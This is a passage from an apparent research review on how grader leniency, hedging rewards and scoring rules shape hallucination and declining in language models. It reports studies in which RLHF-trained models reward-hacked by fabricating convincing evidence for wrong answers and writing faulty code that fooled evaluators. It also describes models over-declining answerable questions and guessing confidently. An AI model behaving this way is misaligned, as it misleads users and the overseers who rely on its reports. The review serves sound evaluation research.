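Those extra correct answers depended on the retrieved documents. Without the documents, training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average share of wrong answers across four question sets from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. The trained model declined more than two thirds of the questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, it declined about 91%. That may be reasonable, since the untrained model had answered only 7.9% of those questions correctly.

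A model can also learn to decline questions it could answer. In R-Tuning, a developer trains the model to reply "I don't know" to the training questions it never answers correctly. Wei and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts at each training question to identify these, then tested the trained model on school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. It declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, while the model without this training got 83.0% right. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

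These experiments concern short answers that are either right or wrong. In a long answer about a source, a model can decline one part and answer the rest, as in "The clinic closed on 3 May, but the item does not give a reason." A single reward for the whole answer cannot treat the two parts differently. Pham and colleagues' copy penalty, for example, led models to refuse many questions that the passages at least partly answered.

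### Rewarding an accurate hedge

TruthRL is not evidence about hedging, because its reward has only three categories: correct, wrong and declined. What a model would learn about answers like "I'm not sure, but it was 1943" depends on the grader. If the grader ignores the hedge, hedging doesn't change the reward. If the grader treats the hedge as declining, the model can neither lose a point nor earn one. A grader with the bias found in EMBER would discourage hedging, and a grader that accepts any claim containing "may" would encourage the model to hedge everything.

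A developer could reward accurate hedging directly by turning each hedge into a number. Let *q* be the probability that the wording conveys, from 0 for a claim left out to 1 for a flat statement. The reward could be 2*q* − *q*² if the claim is true and −*q*² if it is false. A flat statement then earns 1 or −1 and an omitted claim earns 0, as in TruthRL. If the claim is true with probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

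The next table assumes that "probably" conveys 70% and "may" conveys 10%.

| Wording | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average when *p* is 70% | Average when *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| "Probably" | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | −0.35 |
| "May" | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If claim F has a 70% chance of being true, "probably surprised" is the best wording. "May have been losing money" gets almost no credit, so a model would gain little by filling an answer with such claims.

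The Leeds item does not show whether F is true, so the developer would have to replace truth with a grader's rating of how strongly the source supports the claim. Graders would then disagree about strictness again, since one may rate F at 70% and another at 30%. People also differ over what "probably" means, and a model could exploit a grader who takes it to mean a lower probability than readers do.

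## Whether lenient grading rewards confident overreach

A lenient grader accepts weakly supported claims, so a model trained on its verdicts might learn to state guesses as facts. That would require three things, each of which needs its own evidence: the grader accepts some claims it should reject, it accepts them more readily when they sound confident, and training makes such claims more common.

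Whether lenient grading rewards confident overreach also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a lenient grader accepts an invention 60% of the time. Adding it to an otherwise well-supported answer lowers the average score if the score is the share of claims accepted, but raises it if each accepted claim earns a point and rejected claims lose none. Confident wording raises the score only if it makes the grader more likely to accept the claim. If the grader accepts claim G, that the clinic was losing money, equally often with and without "may", dropping the "may" doesn't raise the score.

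### Lenient standards and careless graders

Graders can accept claim F, that the closure took staff by surprise, for very different reasons. One grader may have decided that a likely inference is good enough. Another may trust the sentence because it reads like a news report. A third may not have looked at the source at all. To tell them apart, a developer could show them a polished version of claim G:

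| Grader | Why the grader accepts F | "The clinic closed after sustained financial losses" |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a lenient standard | Two days' notice makes surprise likely | Rejects |
| Trusts fluent writing | The sentence sounds authoritative | Accepts |
| Does not check | Nearly everything passes | Accepts |

Only the first grader is applying a lenient standard. The other two are making mistakes by any standard, including their own. Most of the research on "lenient" graders is about such mistakes, so it provides little evidence on whether a developer should let a grader accept reasonable inferences.

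### What model graders let through

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model graders pass medical reasoning that clinicians have failed. The researchers made five versions of each of 40 reports of rare diseases, from the full report to one without the main clues. Two models wrote a diagnosis and their reasoning for every version. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the accuracy of the diagnosis and the clarity of the writing.

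The researchers then collected 142 clear failures, with scores of 0.25 or less, and gave them to four grading models. Each grader had the full case, the clinicians' scoring guide and the correct diagnosis. A score of at least 0.75 counted as approval.

| Grading model | Failures approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
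| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 of 138 (100%) |

The automated graders had the same scoring guide as the clinicians, so they had not been told to be lenient. In one case they gave full marks to a diagnosis of a blockage in the duodenum, when the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach.

A grader can be strict about one quality and lenient about another. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in "differential reasoning", which means how many alternative diagnoses an answer considers and how well it weighs them. It could compare a diagnosis with the correct one, but it had no reference answer for the reasoning. The 97.0% does not necessarily reflect approval of false claims, because an answer could fail by naming a single diagnosis without stating anything false. The reported percentages also imply that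 there were only 33 of these failures, of which GPT-4o-mini approved 32. The DeepSeek model approved a third of them, but it approved every failure in communication.

Ajmal M. and colleagues report approval rates only for failures. HuatuoGPT's 100% approval rate could mean that it gives high scores to everything, which would make it useless as a grader but not particularly biased toward bad reasoning. All four graders are also small or old.

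A newer grader's scores were much closer to people's when it had a source to check. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had GPT-5.4 and three human raters score a small model's answers to 43 questions about a university's exam rules. GPT-5.4's average score for whether the rules supported the answer was within 0.035 points of the human average on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score for whether the answer was correct was 0.202 points higher than the human average, a tenth of the scale. The human raters also agreed with each other less about correctness (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, compared with 0.89 for support).

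Graders can give the same average score and still disagree about individual answers, and Farinas and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's overall agreement with their raters as only slight to moderate. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that model graders are generally too generous about support. The grader's instructions also matter, as Jacovi and colleagues found when they changed GPT-4o's prompt.

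### Confident wording and human raters

People make similar mistakes when an answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, or neither. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully marked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

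| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Faithfulness errors: crowdworkers | Faithfulness errors: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most errors in those same answers. A faithfulness error here means that the answer misrepresents something in the request, which includes the article when the task is to summarize one. The bias therefore affects checking against a source as well as checking facts.

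The crowdworkers probably did not choose to be lenient. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. The median pay of just over £13 an hour implies they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

The researchers' figures come from small samples. Their percentages imply between 48 and 59 answers for each tone, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is six. The instructions also affected the length of the answers, not just their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them. But the difference in length does not explain why crowdworkers missed so many more of the errors in assertive answers.

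Hosking and colleagues also asked other crowdworkers to rate the answers' overall quality. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality rating far more than a factual or faithfulness error did. Training a model on such ratings would therefore discourage refusals more than errors.

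Later evidence is mixed. In the EMBER tests described earlier, hedges made most of the grading models stricter, which also favors confident answers, but hardly affected the human annotators. The annotators were judging answers to factual questions, which are probably easier to check than a product description or a how-to guide. Confident wording may therefore sway graders most when checking is difficult or they are in a hurry.

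### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains on approval of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts by training a second model to predict people's ratings, then uses those predictions as the reward.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two rewards, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgments of arguments on this task. In a second task, a model wrote computer programs and received a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs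 with a few simple tests of their own.

New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and they earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how approval changed and, for items the model got wrong both times, what share of the wrong answers evaluators approved.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
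|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the models' scores but made their answers barely more correct. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a training score without the improvement the score was meant to measure. The answers also fooled people whose ratings were not used in the training.

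The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence. One question concerned redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model argued loosely, in its own words, for the wrong answer that publishers would gain funds. After training, it defended the same answer with apparent quotations full of figures about benefits to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator was convinced that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", although gains to a national economy would not show that publishers gain.

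The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes.

These evaluators were trying to find the right answer rather than grading leniently. But few people can read a passage of that length in three minutes, let alone check an argument about it, so the study shows that training can exploit a grader who lacks the time to check. Wen and colleagues did not measure how confident the wording was, so the study is not direct evidence that models learn to sound more certain.

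Hosking and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive. Among answers of similar rated quality, those from Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than those from Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores by another method. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

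Wen and colleagues strengthened the case against the reward with a further run, in which models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was the gap between approval and correctness, not reinforcement learning itself. For programs, that gap was a difference in the number of tests, since the reward used two but a program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. However, the two-test reward was a quick check of the kind evaluators used, and no one would defend it as a standard for good programs. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier.

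### Scoring that rewards guessing

Confident errors can also come from how a score treats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues begin with errors that arise before any grading, while a model is first learning to predict text. Some facts, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthdays appear only once in its training text.

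Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, so any guess is worth making. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

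OpenAI's web page on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the grading deducts more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. With a deduction of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51.

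*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a *confidence target* in the question itself. For example, the question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points. The best level of caution depends on the penalty, so a model can't reliably choose it if the penalty is hidden. The paper also recommends adding these instructions to existing benchmarks, because a new hallucination test would have little influence if all the better-known tests kept rewarding guesses.

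Kalai and colleagues later tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score, because some of the discarded answers were right. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the precaution raised the score for every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, where declining cannot help, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, so that part of the result is not evidence about declining.)

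Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the argument names two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for not declining, without separating them by experiment. The paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but an honest answer is different in each.

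*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports giving credit for declining but warns that this requires reliable answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that rightly declines a flawed question loses points under any scoring rule. This would be a serious problem for grading against a source, where Seo and colleagues classed about 16% of the labels in their sample as ambiguous or wrong.

Training experiments support the point about incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave their model full credit both for correct answers and for admitting uncertainty. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy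 on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It answered somewhat fewer questions correctly overall, but it would have got most of the declined questions wrong.

A benchmark can reward guessing however strict its grader is about inference. Suppose a user asks why the Leeds clinic closed. "The news item does not give a reason" is the right answer, but a benchmark that gives no credit for declining scores it zero. Guessing that the clinic was losing money then has the higher expected score, even if the grader is so strict that the guess has only a 1% chance of passing. If declining earned 0.75 points, the model would score better by declining, even with a lenient grader who accepts such guesses 60% of the time. A developer therefore has to set the credit for declining separately from the amount of support that a claim needs.

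### Overgeneralised science summaries

Models also overreach when they have an answer in front of them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared models' summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that most models tended to state results too broadly. A summary might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". A hurried grader could miss such a small change, and some lenient graders would knowingly accept it.

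However, comparing finished summaries cannot show why the models write this way. Lenient grading during training could be the cause, but so could press releases and news stories in the training text, or instructions to keep summaries short, since qualifications are easy to cut.

### Lenient standards in expert hands

Professionals often want a lenient standard. Doctors expect clinical notes to include sensible inferences, which is why Augnito's inference-aware grader accepted them. If experts would accept a claim, a model that learns to make it has learned something useful, and calling it overreach would be a mistake.

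The objection is sound, but it supports the standard, not the grader who applies it. Training a grading model on medical text does not make it judge like a doctor. In *CLExEval*, HuatuoGPT approved every failure it scored. Human expertise is not enough either if the work is rushed. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were experienced in the programming language and could run the code, but with ten minutes to judge, they approved nearly half of the faulty programs the trained model wrote.

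A developer who wants to use a lenient expert standard should therefore test the grader on claims that experts have rejected, in both confident and cautious wording. If the grader accepts many of the confident ones, it is not applying the experts' standard. The developer should repeat the test during training, because the model will increasingly make the kinds of claims the grader wrongly accepts. A grader that made few mistakes on the original model's answers could make many more on the trained model's.

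None of these studies trained the same model under both a strict and a lenient standard of inference with equally careful graders. Wen and colleagues came close when they compared approval with true correctness, but they varied the accuracy of the reward instead of the standard of inference. Chen, Asai and colleagues did relax a standard, but this led their model to produce the less relevant statements described earlier, not bold inventions.

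A direct test could use two graders who both reliably reject inventions like G and differ only in that the lenient one accepts inferences like F. If training with the lenient grader still produced more inventions than training with the strict one, the lenient standard would be the cause. If inventions increased only with a grader who sometimes mistook G for F, the developer could keep the lenient standard but would need a more careful grader.
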